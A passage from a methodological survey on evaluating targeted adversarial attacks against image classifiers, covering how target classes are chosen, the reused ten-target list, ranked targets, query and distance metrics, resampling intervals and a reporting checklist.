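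Results from different papers rarely have this advantage, even when the designs match. Two teams can each choose 200 ImageNet images with five random targets per image and have almost no instances in common. Sparse-RS, for example, reached about 80% success on a ResNet after 20,000 queries in its own paper, and 79.1% after 10,000 queries in the BruSLeAttack paper. The second test used different images and targets and allowed about 200 changed pixels instead of 150, so its similar result neither confirms nor contradicts the first.

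STROKE's main comparison is a less certain case. When Gupta and colleagues reran IMPACT and Patch-RS for one untargeted test on a ResNet-50, the success rates were 0.6 and 1.2 points lower than in the main results. So the main figures for these two attacks seem to come from other runs, perhaps on other images. Differences this small would not matter for the targeted results, where the gaps are much larger, but the rerun included no targeted attacks.

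*Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence, tests BruSLeAttack on its own random samples of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images. Its results can show which defence works best on those images, but are not directly comparable with the success rates in the BruSLeAttack paper. It also averages query counts over successful attacks only, whereas Croce and colleagues usually include failures. In one untargeted Sparse-RS test on ResNet with 50 changed pixels, the average was 686 queries for successful attacks and 1,187 for all attacks. Averaging over successes alone leaves out the hard instances on which the attack fails, so a harder test set does not necessarily raise the average query count.

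## Fixed target lists and ranked targets in transfer attacks

Some transfer attacks have to train a new network for each target class before they alter any images, unlike the sparse attacks that optimise each image separately. Researchers who test these transfer attacks tend to use one short list of targets for every image, and later papers often copy the list.

### The cost of a new target class

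*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack of this kind called TTP. It trains a generator, a network that turns any image into an altered version, until a surrogate model responds to the altered images much as it does to photographs of the target class. Each combination of target class and surrogate needs its own generator, trained with 20 passes through 50,000 source images. A test with one random target for each of 1,000 ImageNet images would involve about 632 different targets, each needing a generator for every surrogate. Once trained, a generator alters each new image in a single step, so tests of these attacks often use tens of thousands of images but only ten targets.

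*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) left a rival attack out of its targeted comparison, partly because that attack needs a new round of training for each target class. Training one generator for several targets partly solves this problem but can weaken the attack. In *Everywhere Attack* (2025), Zeng, Cui and colleagues trained a single generator for ten targets that succeeded 47.3% of the time, while ten separate TTP generators averaged 59.8%.

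### The ten-target setting

The ten classes that Naseer and colleagues used come from *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020), in which Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues trained a small classifier for every target class at each surrogate layer they examined. Doing this for 1,000 classes required too much computation, so they ran most of their tests on ten: grey owl, goose, bulldog, hippopotamus, cannon, fire truck, Model T (an early Ford car), parachute, snowmobile and street sign.

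They describe the ten classes as randomly chosen. But if the class numbers from 0 to 999 are divided into ten blocks of 100, nine of the blocks contain at least one of the chosen classes. A random draw would spread them this evenly only about 2% of the time, so they may have spread the classes out on purpose. That would make the list more varied, because ImageNet puts related classes next to each other.

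Inkawhich and colleagues took their source images from the same ten classes and attacked each image towards the other nine. Naseer and colleagues kept the ten targets but used two sets of source images:

- In the "subset-source" setting, each target has 450 source images, 50 from each of the other nine classes. This covers 90 class pairs.
- In the "all-source" setting, each target has 49,950 source images, 50 from each of the other 999 classes. This covers 9,990 class pairs.

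The choice of source classes made little difference. In the paper's main results, TTP generators trained on ImageNet images had subset-source success rates 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points higher than their all-source rates.

### Tests with more targets

Both teams also tested more targets. Inkawhich and colleagues trained classifiers for all 1,000 classes at one layer of each of two surrogates, then gave each source image a random target. The average success rate of their best attack fell from 34% to 30% with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and rose from 18% to 20% with ResNet-50. They concluded that the ten classes were not special. They also wanted to show that the layers they had picked using the ten classes were still good choices. Those layers did work for other targets, but the team tested no other layers, so they could not show that these were still the best.

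Naseer and colleagues extended their list to 100 targets. The next table gives success rates in percent for TTP and two earlier generator attacks, GAP and CDA, all trained on ResNet-50. The first number in each cell is for ten targets and the second is for 100.

| Victim model | GAP | CDA | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 58.5 / 47.9 | 64.6 / 53.4 | 78.2 / 69.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.7 / 58.1 | 73.6 / 60.3 | 81.6 / 77.5 |
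| ResNet-152 | 64.9 / 54.7 | 70.3 / 57.7 | 80.6 / 75.7 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 61.8 / 49.7 | 69.3 / 51.2 | 78.3 / 74.6 |

Every success rate is lower with 100 targets than with the original ten, by an average of 12 points for GAP, 14 for CDA and 5 for TTP. The original ten therefore seem to be easier for these attacks than most ImageNet classes. The order of the attacks stays the same, and TTP's average lead over CDA grows from 10 points to 19, whereas it should have shrunk if TTP had been tuned to the ten classes.

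The 100 targets include all ten of the original targets. According to the paper, Naseer and colleagues divided ImageNet into 100 sets of ten classes and drew one target at random from each set, but such a draw would include all ten by chance at most once in ten billion times. They probably kept the ten deliberately. The other 90 must therefore be slightly harder on average than they appear from the table.

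### What the average over ten targets hides

Naseer and colleagues also published results for each target, with VGG-16 as the victim model. They compared three versions of TTP. The first trains on unmodified source images with a single surrogate, ResNet-50. The second adds augmentation, so it also trains on rotated, cropped and recoloured copies. The third uses augmentation and four ResNet surrogates. Success rates are in percent.

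| Target class | One surrogate | With augmentation | Four surrogates, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey owl | 56.5 | 56.7 | 85.1 |
| Goose | 80.9 | 84.1 | 94.5 |
| Bulldog | 49.0 | 63.7 | 63.3 |
| Hippopotamus | 43.9 | 94.9 | 97.8 |
| Cannon | 61.9 | 79.5 | 90.5 |
| Fire truck | 82.9 | 91.5 | 95.8 |
| Model T | 56.5 | 76.5 | 90.7 |
| Parachute | 89.4 | 89.8 | 96.1 |
| Snowmobile | 41.3 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
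| Street sign | 72.9 | 80.8 | 90.4 |
| Average | 63.5 | 78.8 | 89.1 |

Augmentation adds 51 points for "hippopotamus" but only 0.2 for "grey owl". The extra surrogates add 28 points for "grey owl" and nothing for "bulldog". If a test had used only one of these targets, its conclusion about which change matters could have depended on the target chosen.

With ten targets, the average is more reliable but still imprecise. For the version with augmentation, the standard error from the choice of targets is about 4 points, even though each target has almost 50,000 images. TTP's average falls by about this much between ten and 100 targets on three of the four networks, so chance in the choice of ten classes could explain the drop. Later papers reuse the same ten classes, so their results all share the error from that choice.

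### One prescribed target per image

The main alternative to a short list comes from a competition at the NIPS 2017 conference, described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018). The organisers collected images that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier, and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 images for development and kept another 5,000 secret for the final scoring. In the targeted track, each attack received an image and one target class.

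The report's dataset description does not explain how the organisers chose the target classes. Random selection would give about 632 different targets for the 1,000 images. An evaluator who has the label file should count the different targets, because a set with one target per image can still use some classes many times.

The competition's scores are hard to compare with later results on the same kind of images. The winning attack scored 40.2% in the targeted track, averaged over 105 defences (calculated from its raw score). The limit on how much each pixel value could change varied from 4/255 to 16/255, whereas later papers usually allow 16/255 for every image. The winning team saw no targeted transfer between models, so they attacked several commonly used models directly, and their score depended on how many defences resembled those models.

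Later papers call the 1,000-image version the "ImageNet-compatible" set. It has far more targets than the ten-target setting and gives every attack the same image-target pairs if researchers keep the original labels. The organisers kept the final images secret so that participants could not overfit to them, but the 1,000-image set is public, and researchers have been able to tune attacks on it for years.

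The competition's source images are also dated. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Appendix for Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2025), wanted images that all 15 of their models classified correctly. Fewer than 400 of the competition images qualified, which would have left at most 400 targets, so they instead used 2,000 ImageNet images that every model classified correctly, with an average confidence above 90%. This test is larger but excludes borderline images, which are often the easiest to attack.

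### Targets ranked by confidence

A third approach is to rank the classes by the model's confidence on the unaltered image and target the same rank for every image, for example the tenth. Rank 2 is normally the most plausible wrong class and rank 1,000 the least. The surrogate and the victim model may rank the classes differently, so a paper needs to state which model's ranking it used.

*Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* claims that random targets make results fluctuate, and supports this with graphs of success rates for attacks on different layers of a network. The graphs are jagged and hard to read, and the paper gives no numbers for how much the results change with a new draw of targets. Inkawhich and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they repeated their 1,000-class test on four random sets of 10,000 images with random targets. The standard deviation of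 every result was below one percentage point. Random targets therefore need not cause large fluctuations if each image has its own target and the test is large.

Ranked targets are more useful for comparing weak attacks. In transfers from VGG-19 to Inception-v3, the Pair-wise Alignment Attack succeeded on only 14 of 5,000 images with random targets, but on 782 with rank 2 as the target. The older Activation Attack went from four successes to 600.

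However, success at rank 2 shows little control over the victim model's output, because the attack may only be good at moving images into the model's second-highest-scoring class. Ozbulak and colleagues found that even untargeted attacks usually move an image into one of the model's five highest-scoring classes.

Rank matters much less for some attacks than for others. Zhao, Liu and Larson introduced the Logit attack in *On Success and Simplicity* (2021). It directly raises the surrogate's score for the target class, and its inventors recommend many more iterations than untargeted attacks need. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tested it with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim model:

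| Target's rank | 2 | 10 | 200 | 500 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit attack's success rate | 83.7% | 83.2% | 74.5% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 52.4% |

The Logit attack still succeeds more than half the time on the least plausible class. In the statistic-alignment study, the momentum iterative method's success rate fell from 52.78% at rank 2 to 0.22% at rank 1,000. The two studies used different surrogate and victim models, so the gap may not be due to the loss function alone. The momentum iterative method also ran for only 20 iterations, which may have been too few to reach less plausible targets.

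*Logit Margin Matters* also proposes three ways of rescaling the surrogate's scores. One of them performs much worse than the other two on targets beyond rank 200. A test at rank 2 or 10 would not have shown this difference, so testing at a single rank is a poor way to choose between attacks.

Results at several ranks can also approximate the average for random targets. A random wrong class is equally likely to have any rank from 2 to 1,000, so the expected success rate is

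ASR = (1/999) · Σ q(r), for r from 2 to 1,000,

where q(r) is the success rate at rank r. If we join the reported points with straight lines, the Logit attack's average comes to about 70%. Zeng and colleagues measured 70.0% for the same attack and pair of networks with random targets. Their result for the least likely class, 51.6%, is also close to the 52.4% in the table. Such close agreement is partly luck, since the two papers need not have used identical settings.

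The same calculation gives 6.7% for the Pair-wise Alignment Attack, compared with a measured 6.08%, and 3.1% for the momentum method, compared with 2.44%. Both estimates are a little high, as we would expect when success falls steeply at first, because the straight lines then run above the true curve. Most of the average comes from ranks beyond 100, so an evaluator who wants to estimate it should test several ranks there.

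### Does the choice of targets change the ranking?

Zeng and colleagues compare three rules for choosing target classes, which is rarely done. Their method attacks a whole image and several of its blocks at the same time, and they combined it with six existing attacks. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over four victim models, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Random targets | Ten fixed targets | Least likely class |
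|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 36.8 | 40.2 | 30.8 |
| Logit | 49.7 | 53.9 | 36.1 |
| Self-universality | 50.7 | 54.6 | 37.2 |
| Margin | 51.3 | 55.1 | 37.0 |
| High-confidence suppression | 54.0 | 57.9 | 40.6 |
| Clean feature mixup | 69.8 | 75.5 | 59.1 |

All six attacks do better on the ten fixed targets than on random ones, by 3 to 6 points. This is further evidence that the ten classes are fairly easy, but it isn't independent of the earlier results, which used the same classes. The attacks rank in the same order under both rules. With the least likely class as the target, only self-universality and margin swap places, and they are 0.2 points apart.

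The choice of rule matters more when comparing success rates from different papers. The Logit attack scores 53.9% in one column and 36.1% in another, a much larger gap than between most neighbouring attacks. Even when papers share a list, their figures may not be comparable because they can use different source images. Inkawhich and colleagues counted only images that both models had classified correctly, while Naseer and colleagues attacked every validation image outside the target class.

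### When a short list is reasonable

The strongest argument for a short target list is that it requires less computation. Without one, researchers could hardly compare generators with other attacks. Zeng and colleagues would have needed 4,000 generators to include TTP in their main tests, one for each combination of 1,000 classes and four surrogates. They instead used ten generators that TTP's inventors had released. TTP averaged 59.8%, higher than every attack in the table except clean feature mixup. But it led high-confidence suppression by only 1.9 points, and ten targets are too few to be sure of a difference that small. Clean feature mixup's 15.7-point lead over TTP is more convincing.

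Another defence, from Inkawhich and colleagues, is that a real attacker would probably care about only certain pairs of source and target classes. This is plausible, but it is a better argument for reporting each target separately than for averaging ten. TTP with augmentation gets a VGG-16 to output "grey owl" 57% of the time and "hippopotamus" 95% of the time, so the average of 79% is a poor estimate for an attacker who wants either one. There is also no reason to think that real attackers would want the ten classes on this list.

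The main objection to reusing a list is that researchers may gradually tune their attacks to it. The results show little sign of this, since TTP's lead grew with 100 targets and the order of the six attacks barely changed. But these are only a few tests, and attacks with a clear lead are the least likely to drop in rank. Researchers can guard against this tuning by choosing layers and other settings on the ten classes and then reporting results on other classes.

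A longer target list is not necessarily more representative. Zeng and colleagues tested universal patterns by averaging over 100 targets, but these were the first 100 classes in ImageNet, which are all animals. The ten-target list includes vehicles, a weapon and a street sign. If animals are easier or harder to imitate than objects, the average over 100 animals will be a precise but biased estimate for ImageNet as a whole.

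### Practice since 2025

Recent papers use different methods, and the choice depends mostly on the type of attack. For attacks that optimise each image separately, most papers seem to use the competition images. Zeng and colleagues say they use them in line with recent work, and Li and colleagues call them widely used but reject them. For attacks that train something for each target, short lists remain common, but papers do not always use the same one. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), for example, uses five ImageNet classes, none of them among the ten above. The ten universal-patch targets of Croce and colleagues have no class in common with those of Inkawhich and colleagues, so "ten targets" does not identify a standard test.

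Some large evaluations avoid the problem by leaving out targeted attacks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, compared 23 attacks and nine defences on 5,000 images, but tested only untargeted attacks because they considered targeted transfer an open problem. Some newer work uses target images instead of target classes. The 2026 study of attacks on models that take both images and text, mentioned earlier, pairs each source image with a target image, so a list of target classes doesn't help. The evaluator has to decide which target images to use and how often to repeat them.

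## Metrics and reporting

Even with a well-chosen test set, an average can mislead by hiding a minority of failures, leaving out the hardest attack instances, or looking far more precise than it is.

### Means, medians and success curves

Suppose attacks A and B run on the same ten attack instances and end at these invented l2 distances:

| Instance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
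| Attack A | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 2.80 | 3.10 |
| Attack B | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

A has the better median, 0.27 against 0.32, but a much worse mean, 0.80 against 0.33. A's median would be the same whether its last two results were 0.32 or 32. HopSkipJumpAttack and RamBoAttack similarly had nearly equal medians but very different means on the balanced CIFAR-10 set.

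We can tell from the mean that A has a problem, but not what the problem is. A's mean would be the same if all ten results were 0.80, yet none of them is near that value. Quantiles are more informative. Nine of A's ten results are at most 2.80, while nine of B's are at most 0.40.

A success curve gives the whole picture by plotting the share of instances that end within each distance limit:

| Distance limit | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
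|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 40% | 70% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Attack B | 10% | 40% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

A is better at tight limits and B at loose ones, so a paper that reports a single limit can make either attack win. The curve also contains the mean. If F(d) is the share of instances within distance d, then

mean distance = ∫ [1 − F(d)] dd, for d from 0 upwards,

which is the area above the curve. For A, about 0.50 of the mean of 0.80 comes from the flat stretch between 0.31 and 2.80, where the curve stays at 80%.

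Some attacks have a fixed distance limit and produce no usable distance when they fail, so their mean distance covers only the successes. The median over all instances is still defined if the attack succeeds on more than half of them, and the success curve is always defined.

Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, report success at several limits and query budgets. They compare a new score-based attack with Square Attack on 1,000 pairs of source and target images from ImageNet. These are the targeted success rates, in percent, against a ResNet-50:

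| l2 limit | Square Attack, 5,000 queries | New attack, 5,000 | Square Attack, 40,000 | New attack, 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 8.4 | 29.6 | 69.9 |
| 4 | 19.3 | 36.3 | 79.6 | 98.6 |
| 6 | 37.4 | 63.2 | 94.0 | 100.0 |

The new attack succeeds more often in every setting, by 5 to 40 points. As the distance limit loosens, its lead grows with 5,000 queries, because both attacks mostly fail at a limit of 2, but shrinks with 40,000 queries, because both mostly succeed at a limit of 6. Reza and colleagues also warn that for two older attacks, any success within the query budget counts, whatever its distance, which can give a false impression of success.

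### Query averages that leave out failures

Averaging query counts over successful runs only can make an attack look fast when it succeeds only on easy images.

The defence in *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies the model's scores by a new random factor at each query, which misleads attacks that follow small changes in the scores. Without the defence, the Bandit attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image against a ResNet-18, with an average of 213 queries. With the strongest version of the defence, it succeeded on 1.56% of images, with an average of 4.4 queries. The second average covers only the 15 or so images on which the attack still succeeded, which took very few queries, so the averages alone would suggest that the defence made the attack 48 times faster.

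A better measure counts each failure at the full budget. If A is the success rate, q̄ the average number of queries over successes and Q the budget, then

capped average = A · q̄ + (1 − A) · Q.

The paper uses a budget of 10,000 queries. It doesn't specify any target classes, so its figures are useful here only for showing the effect of the averaging rule. The last two rows of the table cover a different defence, AAA-sine, which reshapes the scores to mislead attacks. The "Pendulum" version of Square Attack reverses direction whenever it stops making progress.

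| Attack | Success rate | Average over successes | Capped average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, against random logit scaling | 1.56% | 4.4 | 9,844 |
| NES, against random logit scaling | 73.03% | 1,388.6 | 3,711 |
| Square Attack, against AAA-sine | 45.80% | 114.5 | 5,472 |
| Pendulum Square Attack, against AAA-sine | 81.42% | 2,946.1 | 4,257 |

Counting failures reverses the order in both pairs. The Pendulum version seems to need 26 times as many queries as the ordinary attack, mainly because it also succeeds on images where the ordinary one fails.

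The average number of queries over successful attacks also rises with the query budget, because a larger budget adds successes that take more queries. Against one setting of random logit scaling, raising the budget from 1,000 to 10,000 queries increased an attack's success rate only from 51.3% to 56.4%, but its average over successes from 108 to 542 queries.

The capped average also depends on the query budget Q, so two attacks can be compared fairly only at the same Q. It is a lower bound on the average number of queries the attack needs, because a failed attack would have needed more than Q. It equals the area above the curve of success rate against queries, up to Q, so evaluators should publish that curve too.

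Some papers don't state how they count failed attacks when averaging queries. *SPARC* (Ho, Nguyen and Le, 2026) presents an attack that changes coherent regions of an image and claims the lowest query count among the targeted attacks it compares. SPARC averaged 1,614 queries with 65.7% success, while the older EigenBA averaged 2,730 with 80.6% success. SPARC's limit was 20,000 queries. If its failures were counted at that limit, they alone would add 6,860 queries to the average, so the published figure must use another rule. If both averages cover only successes and both attacks had the same limit, counting failures at the limit gives averages of about 7,920 for SPARC and 6,080 for EigenBA. EigenBA would then need fewer queries, although its average l2 distance was 16 times as large.

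### Comparing attacks only where both succeed

Comparing two attacks only on the instances that both solve discards the instances on which they differ most, although it seems fairer because both are measured on the same images and targets.

In a hypothetical test with 100 instances and a budget of 10,000 queries per instance, attack X solves 60 easy instances in 1,000 queries each and 30 harder ones in 8,000 each. Attack Y solves only the 60 easy instances, in 900 queries each. Y uses 10% fewer queries on the instances that both attacks solve. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the average over all 100 instances is 4,000 queries for X and 4,540 for Y.

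*Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Two Adversarial Attacks* (Chitic, Topal and Leprévost, 2022) studies only cases where both attacks succeeded. This restriction suits its purpose, which is to compare the altered images that the two attacks produce, including the noise, the textures and the effects inside the network. The paper states that it does not aim to compare the attacks' performance, but its data show how much the restriction changes a test set.

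One study used ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, with ten source images per pair, and attacked every image on ten convolutional networks. It ran both an evolutionary algorithm, which uses only the network's output scores, and the basic iterative method, which uses its gradient. Each attack had 1,000 runs, 100 per class pair. A run counted as a success only if the network gave the target class a probability of at least 0.999.

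| Source → target | Evolutionary algorithm | Basic iterative method | Both succeed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus → bannister | 52 | 33 | 25 | 19 |
| Acorn → rhinoceros beetle | 81 | 77 | 62 | 4 |
| Baseball → ladle | 65 | 22 | 11 | 43 |
| Broom → dingo | 76 | 67 | 52 | 9 |
| Brown bear → pirate | 38 | 4 | 4 | 34 |
| Canoe → Saluki | 80 | 61 | 54 | 19 |
| Hippopotamus → trifle | 83 | 61 | 52 | 22 |
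| Llama → agama | 80 | 66 | 52 | 14 |
| Maraca → conch | 81 | 75 | 59 | 6 |
| Mountain bike → strainer | 80 | 83 | 66 | −3 |
| Total | 716 | 549 | 437 | 167 |

Each pair makes up 10% of the original test, but among the 437 shared successes, "brown bear → pirate" makes up 0.9% and "mountain bike → strainer" 15.1%. An average distance over them would therefore barely reflect the hardest pair.

Comparing only the runs in which both attacks succeeded also excludes 279 runs in which only the evolutionary algorithm succeeded, 112 in which only the basic iterative method did, and 172 in which both failed. Reporting the number of runs with each of these four outcomes with the results takes one line and lets readers see what the comparison leaves out.

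The evolutionary algorithm's lead depends on the strict definition of success. The basic iterative method made the network output the target class in all 1,000 runs, so no attack could beat it under the usual definition, which requires only that output. It also ran for only five steps, whereas the evolutionary algorithm could run for 103,000 generations. Papers that report success rates therefore need to state what counted as success and when each attack stopped.

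### An interval for the difference between two attacks

Attack instances that share a target class or a source image are not independent, as the design effect showed. An evaluator can allow for this by resampling whole groups of results:

1. Make a table with one row per attack instance, including failures. Record the source image, the target class and the result of each attack. If there are several seeds, average the results over them.
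2. Subtract one attack's result from the other's in every row.
3. Draw as many target classes as the test contains, with replacement, so that some classes come up several times and others not at all.
4. Draw the source images in the same way.
5. Weight each row by the number of times its target was drawn multiplied by the number of times its image was drawn. Calculate the weighted average of the differences.
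6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several thousand times. Report the original difference with the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the new ones.

Subtracting one attack's results from the other's before resampling keeps them paired. The following table shows invented results for three images, each with three target classes. A value of 1 means only attack A succeeded, −1 means only attack B succeeded, and 0 means both succeeded or both failed.

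| | Dog | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Image 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The values add up to 3, so A leads by 3/9, or 33.3 points. Suppose the first draw gives dog twice and truck once, along with image 1 once and image 3 twice. The four remaining cells have these weights:

- Image 1, dog: 1 × 2 = 2
- Image 1, truck: 1 × 1 = 1
- Image 3, dog: 2 × 2 = 4
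- Image 3, truck: 2 × 1 = 2

The new difference is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 0)/9 = 66.7 points. Other draws give other values, and the spread of those values forms the interval. A real test needs far more than three images and three targets.

This double resampling is Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap, which tends to overestimate the standard error. If results depended on neither the image nor the target, the estimate would be about √3 times too large. When each image has only one target, resampling the targets together with all their images is enough.

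Chitic and colleagues' data fit that simpler case because each class pair has its own source images and its own target. We can therefore resample the ten pairs, keeping all 100 runs of each pair together. The table compares this method with two mistaken ones. We calculated the approximate intervals from the standard errors.

| Method | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the 16.7-point lead |
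|---|---|---|
| Treat all 1,000 runs as independent | 1.9 | 13 to 20 |
| Resample the class pairs, keeping the attacks paired | 4.2 | 9 to 25 |
| Resample the class pairs separately for each attack | 9.1 | −1 to 35 |

Without pairing, the interval includes zero. Leaving out either pairing or grouping changes the standard error by a factor of about two.

The interval applies to new class pairs attacked on the same ten networks. A claim about other networks would require resampling the networks as well. Similarly, an evaluator who tests all ten CIFAR-10 targets and makes claims only about CIFAR-10 should keep the targets fixed and resample only the images.

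Resampling still underestimates the standard error when there are few groups. With T groups, the estimate is too small by a factor of √((T − 1)/T), which is about 5% for ten targets and 11% for five. A small sample may also contain none of the hard targets, and no resampling method can correct for that.

### Results for separate targets

A macro-average is the average of the success rates for each target class. Suppose an attack succeeds on 95% of 800 instances with one target and on 40% of 50 instances with each of four others. The success rate over all 1,000 instances is 84%, while the macro-average is 51%. The two are equal when every target has the same number of instances, as in the study of ten class pairs.

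Another useful figure is the average success rate over the worst tenth of targets. With ten targets, this is the lowest rate, which is 38% for the evolutionary algorithm (average 71.6%) and 4% for the basic iterative method (average 54.9%). But each target has only one source class, so "pirate" may be a hard target only when the source image shows a bear.

The average success rate on the worst tenth of targets should be measured with many images per target, because chance alone makes some targets look harder than they are. Suppose an attack has a true success rate of 80% for each of 100 targets. The worst ten would appear to average about 56% with ten images per target, and about 73% even with 100. To avoid this bias, the evaluator can use half the images to identify the worst targets and the other half to measure their success rates. With only one image per target, the measure is useless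 because every target's rate is either 0% or 100%.

For each attack, a table should list the number of instances and successes for every target class. Readers can use it to calculate the macro-average, check how much a result depends on one class, and resample the targets. With 1,000 targets, the table belongs in a data file.

### What recent papers disclose

Readers can make these checks only if a paper describes its test set. The table compares two recent papers on targeted score-based attacks, which both use 1,000 ImageNet source images.

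| Disclosure | SPARC (2026) | GSBA^K (2025), description of the ImageNet test |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for choosing targets | Not stated | Uses the model's label for a paired target image, but not how that image was chosen |
| Number of distinct targets | Not stated | Not stated |
| List of attack instances | None | None mentioned, though the code is public |
| Random seeds | Not stated | Not stated |
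| Spread across targets | Averages only | Averages only, though the paper also tests best and worst target sets on PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 classes |

The omissions make SPARC's targeted success rate hard to interpret. The standard error of the 65.7% would be about 1.5 points if each image had its own random target, but about 20 points if all 1,000 images shared one target and success rates varied between targets with a standard deviation of 20 points. Ho and colleagues don't give enough detail to rule out either case.

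Four recent papers discussed earlier describe their targets more clearly. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* names the classes in its tests of several targets and gives a success rate for each. Zeng and colleagues compare three selection rules, Gupta and colleagues use one random target per image, and Filus and Cruz-Duarte choose the most and least similar class names. The six papers are a small, non-random sample, so they cannot show how common each omission is.

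### What AttackBench standardises

AttackBench is a benchmark for gradient-based attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes its tests of 102 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with nine networks. Every attack is run against the same models with the same query budget, which counts both predictions and gradient computations. The benchmark records the smallest successful change found within the budget, even if the attack later moved away from it.

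For each attack, the benchmark plots the model's accuracy against the size of the allowed change. It also plots a best-known curve, using the smallest change that any attack found for each image. An attack's score on a model depends on the area between its curve and the best-known one, and a score of 1 means the two coincide. The benchmark averages the scores over all the models and ranks the attacks separately for each distance measure.

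For example, in the invented distances at the start of this section, the smaller of the two distances on each instance averages 0.29. Attack A's mean distance is 0.51 above that average and attack B's is only 0.04 above, so B is much closer to the best known result despite its worse median. However, the score is relative, so a new attack that finds smaller changes can worsen the scores of all the others.

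Implementations of the same attack also scored very differently in the benchmark. One version of APGD, an automatic form of projected gradient descent, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in another library scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the loss function. An outdated or faulty implementation of a rival attack can therefore make a new attack look better than it is.

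Unequal computation can have the same effect. Zhao and colleagues compared five transfer attacks that average over randomly transformed copies of an image. Earlier papers had often used different numbers of copies for different attacks. When all five used the same number, the oldest, DI, did best in every test.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* counts any misclassification as success and does not mention targeted attacks, so its ranking is not evidence about which targeted attack is strongest. Its scoring method would be easy to adapt. Each image would need a fixed target class, and the best known result would be the smallest change that any attack found for that image and target. Designers of a targeted version would still have to decide how to choose the targets.

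### A reporting checklist

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The rule for choosing target classes | Taking success on easy targets for average success |
| The number of distinct targets and of instances per target | Treating thousands of results from a few targets as independent |
| A file listing every source image, target class and starting image | Comparing attacks on different instances without noticing |
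| How many images the victim model misclassified before the attack, and whether the test kept them | Counting the model's own mistakes as successful attacks |
| The definition of success, the distortion limit, the query budget and the stopping rule | Comparing attacks that had different tasks or allowances |
| Success rates at several distortion limits and query budgets | Choosing the one setting that favours an attack |
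| The mean, median and 90th percentile of distance | Hiding a minority of very bad results |
| The average number of queries with failures counted at the full budget | Making an attack look fast because it solves only easy instances |
| The numbers of instances that both attacks, only one attack or neither solved | Dropping the hard instances from a comparison |
| The random seeds, and whether new seeds also changed the images or targets | Mistaking the attack's own randomness for the full uncertainty |
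| The paired difference between attacks, with an interval from resampling targets and images | Declaring a winner because of a lucky choice of targets |
| The macro-average, the worst tenth of targets and a table of all targets | Hiding classes that the attack can hardly ever reach |
| The source and version of each attack's code, and the computation allowed | Blaming a rival method for a faulty copy or a smaller budget |
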